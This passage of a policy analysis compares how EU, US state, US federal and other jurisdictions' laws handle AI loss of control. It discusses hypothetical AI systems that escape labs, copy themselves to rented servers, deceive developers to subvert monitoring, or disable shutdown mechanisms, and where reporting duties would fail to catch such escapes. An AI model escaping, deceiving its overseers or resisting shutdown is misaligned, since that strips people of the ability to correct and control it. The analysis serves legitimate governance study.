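*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, and that Meta refused. Meta must still meet the duties in Article 55 if it provides a model with systemic risk. But it could argue that loss of control isn't a systemic risk under Article 3(65), which signatories have in effect agreed not to do.

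In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They explained that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and, unlike harmonised standards, don't give a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the code can use this as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office may still disagree.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. It was never clear whether general validity would have bound Meta, and the question is now moot. In the recital explaining the change, the one passage devoted to the code's legal effect, lawmakers wrote that providers may rely on codes under Article 54(2), which is about companies' legal representatives. They almost certainly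 meant Article 55(2).

The changes to the use-based rules were much larger:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | August 2026 | unchanged |

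Article 14 is among the postponed provisions, so the Act's clearest rule about a stop button doesn't bind anyone yet. Lawmakers also stopped most high-risk rules from applying directly to industrial machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including oversight rules for factory robots, into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

At the same time, the AI Office became the only authority for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a developer's own chatbot. For these systems, it can inspect premises in the EU, copy records, order access and impose daily penalties. These powers would help officials investigate an agent that a company had put on sale, but they don't remove the research exclusion for an agent still in testing.

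### The first four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the European Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

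The AI Office quickly began using its powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, contrasts this with the very cooperative approach of the year before. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents.

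The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. China's release rules don't require officials to ask about this.

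Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying in Dublin that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Xi Jinping had said almost the same thing in Shanghai in July. The difference in enforcement matters more than the similar wording, because Virkkunen's officials can fine a developer for a poor risk assessment, while Chinese regulators have no comparable duty to enforce.

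The EU has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the first formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip into January. If they open, the companies will have a chance to test the Act's research exception.

Even if the AI Office won, it would face two practical limits. The first is its small staff. In July it had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission had asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. The second is that withdrawal and recall come from product law, and they work well when the manufacturer knows roughly where its products are. Ordering OpenAI to withdraw a model from the European market would stop it from selling the model there, but wouldn't retrieve a copy running on somebody else's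 server.

### Apply AI and the model rules

The Apply AI Strategy, which the Commission published in October 2025, is the nearest European equivalent to AI Plus in purpose. It aims to spread AI through European industry and public services, encourages organisations to consider AI first when solving problems, and directs about €1 billion towards adoption. It is a policy paper and puts no duties on developers.

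If programmes like this crowd out loss-of-control risk, we would expect the rules for general-purpose models to have weakened after October 2025. The Commission proposed the Omnibus the following month, which fits that timing. The Omnibus also has a small textual link to the strategy. It softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and the recital explaining this change gives the Apply AI Alliance, the strategy's discussion forum, a role in promoting such skills.

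But the weakening mostly doesn't fit the theory that loss-of-control risk gets crowded out. Lawmakers postponed the rules for hiring tools, lifts and medical devices, but they left Article 55 and the 10^25 threshold intact, and enforcement began on schedule. The code lost a possible route to wider legal force, which is a modest loss. Officials have since paid more attention to loss of control, though probably more because of the summer's incidents than because of anything in the Act.

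The code of practice also treats adoption and safety as compatible aims. Its stated objectives include promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and it requires companies to plan for models that deceive them.

Lawmakers may have found it easier to delay rules that burdened thousands of European manufacturers than rules for a handful of mostly American developers. They attributed the delay to late technical standards and higher-than-expected compliance costs, and both reasons apply mainly to the use-based rules. Whatever their motives, the separate category for models mattered, because if Article 14 had been the EU's only rule about keeping AI under control, a delay meant to help industry would have postponed that protection too.

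The research exception is a better example of innovation policy limiting the model rules. EU lawmakers included it to support innovation and avoid undermining research and development. The drafters of China's Interim Measures excluded internal use for similar reasons. But EU lawmakers agreed on the research exception in 2024, more than a year before Apply AI, in the same negotiations that produced the general-purpose category.

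## What do "frontier" and "AGI" add in American law?

California requires its largest AI developers to assess the danger from models they use only internally. China's release rules don't apply to such models, and the EU's AI Act may not. California's statute also names loss of control in its binding definitions, whereas the EU leaves the term to a voluntary code. The main weakness of California's statute is that developers usually have to report a loss of control to the state only after someone has been hurt.

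Congress has not passed a general AI law, so states have written their own, with different terms. California and New York regulate frontier developers, while Colorado regulates automated decisions about people. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and several proposals in Congress would override state AI laws this way. Other proposals would write "superintelligence" into federal law.

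### California's frontier developers

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. In the statute's opening findings, legislators list loss of control among the possible catastrophic risks of advanced AI, alongside hacking and biological attacks (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The ten thousand chips that would reach the EU's threshold in about twelve days would need almost four months to reach California's. The total includes later fine-tuning and other major changes, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, so the law can apply well before there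 is a product.

Most of the demanding duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the act's penalty clause covers only large developers, so the state couldn't use it to fine a smaller one for hiding an incident.

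Revenue is a poor guide to danger here. A start-up might raise billions of dollars and spend it all on training a very capable model before selling anything. With no revenue, it would have none of the duties to assess internal risks, although regulators would especially want to hear from a company that plans to build superintelligence before releasing a product.

Legislators expected the definitions to go out of date. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to them every year, but only legislators can adopt those changes. Legislators also acknowledged in the findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks.

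### Models that stay inside the company

Every large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. It must also cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from both insiders and outsiders.

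If a developer wants an unreleased model to write most of the code for its successor, its framework must describe how it reviews the risks and safeguards before using a model "extensively" in this way. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. These duties don't depend on whether the developer plans to release the model, which is the question that makes the EU's research exception so awkward.

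The framework can still be weak, because legislators set no minimum standard for its contents and the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The company has a reason to promise little, since the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. Signatories of the European code also set their own limits, but the EU's AI Office can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power SB 53 does not give Californian officials.

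The penalties are small for companies of this size. They are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. By comparison, a company with a turnover of $50 billion could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion.

### Injury first, report afterwards

The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

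That is a reasonable threshold for a duty to look ahead, since a company needn't wait for deaths before assessing whether they could happen. But it leaves out gradual harm. If hundreds of copies of an escaped model each stole a few million dollars over a year, lawyers could argue about whether this was one incident or hundreds. Passive loss of control, which comes from gradually handing decisions to AI, may never involve an incident.

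The reporting duty has a bigger gap. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone or something gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them out of the company, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

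A model that copied itself to a rented server without hurting anyone would not meet the first three conditions. It would meet the fourth only if it had deceived its developer while escaping and the episode pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. If it escaped through a badly configured network without deceiving its developer, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it. The developer probably wouldn't have to report an escaped model that did $200 million of damage to another company's computers either, provided that it injured nobody and deceived nobody at the developer.

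The third condition may suit operational loss of control, such as an industrial accident, better than the escapes that worried legislators. It has no minimum scale, so one injury is enough, and the act never defines "loss of control". A developer might well have to report a frontier model that steered a forklift into a warehouse worker, but might not have to report the same model spreading to servers in three countries if it did no damage.

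The clause on deception is the most useful of the four because it doesn't require an injury. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is sensible because companies would otherwise have a reason not to test for it. The exclusion is fairly narrow. If a model hid its actions during a test of its hacking skills, the developer couldn't rely on the exclusion, because the test was designed to measure something else.

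Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is a long time if copies of a model are spreading. The European code allows five days when a model steals its own weights, even if no one is hurt.

California may learn of some harmless escapes from employees rather than companies. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if no one has been injured, and it also covers general models below the 10^26 threshold. Under AGORA's text of the law, an engineer is therefore free to report some dangers that the company has no duty to report.

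### New York's two versions

New York's legislature originally wanted a stricter law. It passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

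The original bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), differs considerably from New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended:

| | SB 53 | RAISE, original | RAISE, amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Must the developer report an escape that hurts nobody? | Usually not | Yes, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Usually not |
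| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The original bill had the better reporting trigger for loss of control. Developers would have had to report the "escape of the model weights", the critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to, as long as the event provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if it injured nobody. The bill also covered some smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model (knowledge distillation), which might be very capable while needing far fewer than 10^26 operations.

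In effect, the amendment removed the best provision in New York's law for detecting an escape but added better ones for preventing it. Legislators made evading human control part of the definition of catastrophic risk, whereas the original had mentioned it only as something for developers to test. They also added California's explicit duty to manage risks from internal use.

New York's law will still have stronger administration than California's. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and must help pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must report on internal risks every three months unless that office agrees to an alternative. The office can also write new reporting rules. This power may be broad enough to bring back the requirement to report harmless escapes, although a developer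 could object that legislators deliberately removed it.

Describing AI as a "frontier" technology didn't protect the bill from being weakened. Both versions regulated frontier models based on computing power and potential catastrophe, but the later version cut maximum penalties by 90% and dropped the release ban. A switch to talking about AI as an industrial tool does not explain why New York's governor and legislators accepted these changes.

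### Colorado's law about decisions

Colorado took a different approach in 2024, when it became the first American state to pass comprehensive AI regulation. Its AI Act covered "high-risk" systems and required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as hiring software unfairly rejecting older applicants.

The law never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026 amid heavy criticism from industry, and after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

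Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The law also replaces the term "high-risk" with "automated decision-making technology" that companies use to make "consequential decisions" about people. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas the law covers, including jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. When a tool "materially influences" such a decision, companies will mostly have to provide transparency and certain rights to the people affected. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

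Colorado's law applies to an employer that uses AI to choose whom to hire, regardless of how many operations went into training the model. It doesn't apply to a model that escapes from a laboratory, because that model isn't helping anyone decide on a loan or a job. The same was true of the 2024 act, so the rewrite didn't weaken any protection against loss of control.

Colorado's omission doesn't fit the crowding-out claim well. The 2024 legislators were worried about what AI was already doing to job applicants and borrowers, not trying to spread it through industry. That worry can lead to rules about uses, just as enthusiasm for adoption can. The state's lack of major frontier developers can't fully explain the omission either, because New York applies its law to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and Colorado could have done the same.

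### Washington and the state laws

The closest American counterpart to AI Plus is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, a month before China's programme. According to the plan, slow adoption by large organisations is holding back the benefits of AI, and it calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. It also recommends government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and a research programme on how to interpret and control AI systems and make them more robust.

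The Action Plan, then, goes further than AI Plus on control, but it treats control mainly as a condition for using AI more widely. It argues that people don't understand frontier models well enough to predict their behaviour, which makes the models hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This is a good reason to fund research, and an army that can't rely on its AI does have a control problem, but the plan doesn't require developers to keep a model from escaping.

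In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding. It also criticised Colorado's rule on algorithmic discrimination. The state dropped that rule five months later, though the lawsuit and industry complaints may have influenced that decision more than the order did. The order could not repeal any state law by itself, and Hochul signed the original RAISE Act eight days after it.

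Congress could go further. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, suggests that House bill H.R. 9925 could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.

The main bipartisan proposals of 2026 combined new duties with limits on the states. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that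 a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

If that federal ban is worded to block state rules on model development, it could remove the rules that cover escaped models while leaving the rules on hiring software in place. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely regulate how companies develop models, so they are obvious targets. Colorado's law regulates how employers, banks and insurers use finished tools, so it would have a better chance of surviving. Whether the ban made people less safe would depend on how strong the federal duties were.

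In September a group of senators discussed a stronger measure. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposed "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Neither California nor New York can block a model merely because it is dangerous, so trading the state laws for this federal power might have been worthwhile even for people who like those laws.

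But the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

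This record doesn't support the idea that talk of adoption keeps catastrophic risk off the agenda. Fourteen months after the Action Plan, members of both parties were negotiating over who should have the power to stop a dangerous model, though they hadn't produced a federal law. The greater threat to binding rules is preemption, in which Congress would override the state laws and replace them with something weaker.

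### Can a law define superintelligence?

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a more ambitious federal bill on the day California enacted SB 53. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it.

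The bill defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, all of which a system must have or be easy to modify to have:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for "long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks".
- It can "potentially exhibit" an ability to change itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

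A regulator would struggle to apply any of these. It is unclear whether an agent that works alone for two days works for a long stretch. To decide whether AI matches people in "most" domains, someone would have to list the domains and choose which people to compare it with, since a system might translate better than an average adult but worse than a professional. The third characteristic may be too broad, because with both "potentially" and "plausibly" in it, it might cover any coding agent that can edit its own software. A system that only matches people would also qualify as superintelligent, although most writers would call it AGI.

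This matters less than one would expect, because the bill's duties don't depend on the definition. They apply to anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to develop a system for interstate or foreign commerce, starting when they take steps to begin a training run. The developer would have to take part in the testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The penalty for refusing, or for releasing a model without complying, would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California's $1 million is a maximum. The bill treats superintelligence mainly as something for the Energy Department to study and prepare for, with nationalisation among its options.

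So the duties would begin early enough, but they might not achieve much, because developers would have to take part in the tests without having to pass them. Under this bill, a company could receive an official report that its model disables shutdown mechanisms and still lawfully release the model. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) strongly supports the bill, partly as an institutional foundation for later rules. That is a fair description, since the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days.

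Unlike California's definition, the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" does not require that anyone be injured. A system need only disobey its instructions, operate beyond its intended scope, pursue unintended goals or subvert shutdown. Read literally, this covers both a model that copies itself abroad and a chatbot that answers in French after its user asked for English. A reporting duty based on this definition would overwhelm officials with trivial cases. The breadth is less of a problem for a research programme, because researchers can ignore those cases.

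LegisLetter's bill-tracker page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no progress on the bill beyond its referral to a committee on the day the senators introduced it.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to do so. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the bill as "forthcoming".

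Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offers two alternative definitions of superintelligence. Under the first, a system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". This test is easier to meet than Hawley and Blumenthal's "most", and a prosecutor could argue that chatbots already on sale meet it, so the ban might apply too early. Under the second, a system must be able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Nobody could safely run a full test of that ability, and a definite answer would come too late to be of use, so the ban might apply too late as well.

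Vague wording is a serious defect in a law that carries prison sentences of up to 20 years, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't make clear what they forbid. Other parts of the proposal are easier to apply. A new federal agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. An inspector can test for that capability without deciding whether the model is superintelligent. Advanced AI development would also stop until the agency had written its rules, and this protection wouldn't depend on recognising superintelligence either.

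AGI has already entered federal law in a more modest way. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose work includes studying possible routes to AGI and preparing policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than today's. The committee can start that work before people agree on what AGI is, because nobody's legal duties depend on the definition. It plans for the armed forces and doesn't regulate private developers. Its policies could still matter a good deal, because California's and New York's laws both exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so neither would cover the Pentagon losing control of one of its own systems.

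## What do surveys of many countries' laws show?

Most governments have no domestic frontier developer to regulate. Their laws get less attention than those of China, the EU and the United States, but they provide many more cases for studying whether how a government talks about AI is linked to what it requires. One research team has read 101 texts from twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Another has used a language model to classify about 1,000 documents, most of them American. Both projects count what the texts contain, which helps to find gaps but does much less to explain them.

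### 101 texts from twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues surveyed the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. By published estimates, no company based in any of them had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for California's frontier law. Five researchers reviewed the official texts in June and July 2026. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, to test models or check claims about them, and to report serious incidents. They also looked for prohibitions and any arrangements for detecting breaches.

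A text qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to general-purpose models. Any provision on loss of control counted automatically, as did any on AI helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers defined loss of control to include systems that resist correction or shutdown and systems that recursively improve themselves. They included temporary loss of control, so their definition is broader than Bengio and colleagues'. If anything, the survey should overstate how often governments write about the risk.

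The team found 382 relevant provisions, of which 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the 85 and Brazil has 18. Half the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, although EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany.

Of the 20 binding instruments, 15 don't define the class of AI they apply to. Many of these are laws on online safety, elections or crime, which don't always need such a definition. A legislature can ban fake sexual images of children, for example, without defining a general-purpose model. But loss of control is harder to regulate this way, because an escaped model may produce no illegal image or suspicious payment that an older law would cover.

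Governments that define a class of AI tend to define it by what it produces. Of the 52 definitions in the survey, 27 use the term "generative AI" and only eight use "general-purpose AI". China's Interim Measures also focus on content, which has the same drawback for addressing loss of control.

The prohibitions also mostly target uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues classed 90 of the 127 as bans on a use (such as manipulating voters), 24 as bans on a capability and 13 as bans on an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Inspectors can test for a capability before a model's release, but they can enforce a ban on a use only once somebody has misused the model. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

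### How often loss of control appears

The researchers also recorded which risks each risk-assessment provision names. A single provision can name several:

| Risk | Risk-assessment provisions that name it |
|---|---|
| Cross-cutting risks | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyberattacks | 21 |
| Democracy and manipulation of society | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 11 |
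| Concentration of power | 5 |

Of the eleven provisions on loss of control, five require an assessment before release, and all five are European. Four others assign the assessment to a public authority. The EU has only one risk-assessment provision in binding law, so at least four of the five European provisions must be soft law, such as the voluntary code of practice. Fewer than a quarter of all risk-assessment provisions require anyone to share the results with an authority.

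Few officials would dismiss nuclear or biological weapons as science fiction, yet the provisions in the table mention them only as often as loss of control. So scepticism about runaway AI can't be the whole reason why they mention loss of control so rarely. Enthusiasm for adopting AI might crowd out both risks, and China's AI Plus omits both. But the table isn't evidence that governments have neglected loss of control in particular.

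In the domains where harm could be most severe, more than half of the bans in the survey concern loss of control, though nearly three quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates, where they are almost all non-binding. Only one ban in the survey concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Tests are even rarer. Of the survey's 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, only four call for what the researchers label controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system and whether it resists shutdown. Three are from New South Wales and one is from India. None are from the EU, even though companies that sign its code must evaluate their models for loss of control. This is probably because of how the researchers labelled the European tests, so a difference of two or three provisions should not be given much weight.

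Some limits of the survey matter more for loss of control than for other risks. The survey omits most laws that never mention general-purpose AI or its particular risks, so it would have missed an ordinary safety law that required a working off switch. It also omits duties to report near misses, so its reporting counts would not include a rule like the one in New York's original bill, which covered escapes that hurt nobody. It also excludes defence and national security.

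The survey's definitions and categories also come partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. The survey has 587 records, made up of 382 provisions and 205 findings that a provision was absent. The team used Anthropic's Claude to help extract 471 of these records, and a researcher checked each of the 471 against the source. The team relied on machine-assisted translation for Korean texts. To check whether loose definitions had distorted the results, the researchers repeated the main analysis without the twelve texts that qualified only because they defined some type of generative AI, and the pattern became clearer.

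### A thousand mostly American documents

The larger dataset uses AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, standards and policy documents. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) sorted the archive's documents by a list of AI risks drawn up at MIT. According to CSET, they first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then used the best-performing model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 documents. The April 2026 update, MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), extended the analysis to over 1,000.

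The MIT AI Risk Initiative's list of risks includes AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The initiative's written findings give no figure for this risk, but it ranks somewhere in the middle, since it is not among the five most covered risks or the five least covered. More documents cover security attacks, privacy and lack of robustness, while fewer cover environmental harm, centralisation of power and the risks of many AI systems interacting.

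Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because it would count texts about misalignment rather than loss of control. Lack of robustness, one of the most covered risks, is closer to operational loss of control, since it would include a robot that misreads its sensors. An archive can contain a lot about malfunctioning machines but very little about models that resist shutdown.

The machine classification may also overstate coverage. The MIT team warns that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when it merely contains the language of governance. MIT AI Risk Initiative's older *AI Governance Map* page says the model classified "governance failure" too poorly for that result to be usable, but the newer findings still list governance failure among the most covered risks. If the model confuses documents that set up oversight with documents about oversight failing, it might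 also count a bill requiring caseworkers to review benefit decisions as a bill about uncontrollable AI.

A comparison on six documents couldn't rule out errors like these, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* says systematic validation is still under way. Most documents in the dataset are proposals from the American federal government, so it mainly reflects what American officials and legislators have considered doing.

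A survey's results can depend a good deal on which documents it includes. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 prominent instruments by hand on a scale from 0 (the risk is absent) to 3 (there are provisions with enforcement). The average across all risks was 0.64. Of eight groups of risks, alignment and control scored highest at 1.04, roughly the score for a mere mention, and economic risks scored lowest. This is one person's scoring, and the 21 include the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic, which cover alignment more than most laws do. Someone who selects texts for their relevance to frontier AI will find more about losing control of it.

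### Korea and New South Wales

Averages hide the most useful cases, in which a text's vocabulary doesn't match its legal effect. Outside the EU, Korea has the strongest law in Schwab and colleagues' survey. The law's title, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of a Trust Foundation, puts industrial promotion first. Yet the act and its Enforcement Decree of January 2026 require AI businesses, including developers, to assess and manage risks.

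The decree also sets a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. To be covered, a model must cross that threshold and also pass tests of whether it is state of the art and how severe its effects could be. The survey's criterion for choosing countries implies that no Korean company had crossed 10^26 by the end of July, so for now the threshold could apply only to foreign developers.

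Korean legislators didn't name loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. The duties they wrote refer to matters such as critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. These duties might still cover loss of control, because a developer that thoroughly assessed the danger to critical infrastructure would have to ask whether its model could break into a power company on its own initiative. But a developer that preferred not to run that test could point out that the law doesn't mention it. The act and decree also don't require anyone to report a serious incident.

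The Korean case also casts doubt on the survey's summary finding that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. In their detailed findings, Schwab and colleagues list Article 30 of the Korean act as such a requirement. The detailed version is probably right, since it cites the article and matches their later description of Korea's law.

Officials in the Australian state of New South Wales wrote about loss of control much more plainly. The state's 2026 AI Assessment Framework sets rules for how government agencies adopt AI. It includes questions about whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. It also covers limits on self-replication and "kill switches" that work in real time.

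A government circular makes the framework mandatory for state agencies, but it doesn't bind the companies that sell to them. If the transport department wants an agent to reschedule trains after a breakdown, for example, it has to ask about shutdown and self-preservation, and it can decline to buy the agent if the answers are bad. But it can't order the developer to change the underlying model, and it may have to rely on the developer's own test results. The framework also doesn't apply if the model escapes from the laboratory before anyone offers it to the department.

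New South Wales is therefore a clear counterexample to the idea that people who think about AI in terms of its uses will forget about loss of control. It also illustrates how little it achieves to mention loss of control in rules for the customer. Korea imposes an enforceable duty on developers without mentioning loss of control, and that is probably more useful for an escape during testing, provided the regulator reads the duty broadly.

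### India, the Emirates, Japan and Britain

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 say that a person should approve an AI system's critical autonomous actions. This is sensible for an agent that controls a chemical plant and would prevent some accidents, but it assumes that the agent will stop and ask. The guidelines are also voluntary. India's only binding instrument in the survey is a set of rules for online intermediaries, such as social media platforms.

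The guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents, with no threat of penalty for reporting. Schwab and colleagues count most missing penalties as a weakness, but here the drafters deliberately left them out so that companies would be franker. For near misses, which companies can easily keep to themselves, franker reporting might be worth the loss of deterrence.

The Emirati texts are the oddest in the survey, because a ministry with an economic mission wrote some of the most categorical language anywhere about AI acting against people. In December 2022, the ministry responsible for AI, the digital economy and remote work published ethics principles ruling out AI systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. At that time the EU had no general-purpose category, and most governments were not yet discussing frontier models. Largely because of such texts, the Emirates have ten bans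 on capabilities, more than any other jurisdiction. But the principles are advisory and use the word "should", and the Emirates impose no duty to report serious AI incidents.

The only binding provisions in the United Arab Emirates come from the data protection regulations of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws. They restrict the commercial use of autonomous systems that process personal data. One of the conditions, which accredited certifiers can check, concerns keeping control of the system. This is a legal requirement about control in a law unrelated to frontier AI, but it would not apply to a model that had not yet processed personal data or entered commercial use.

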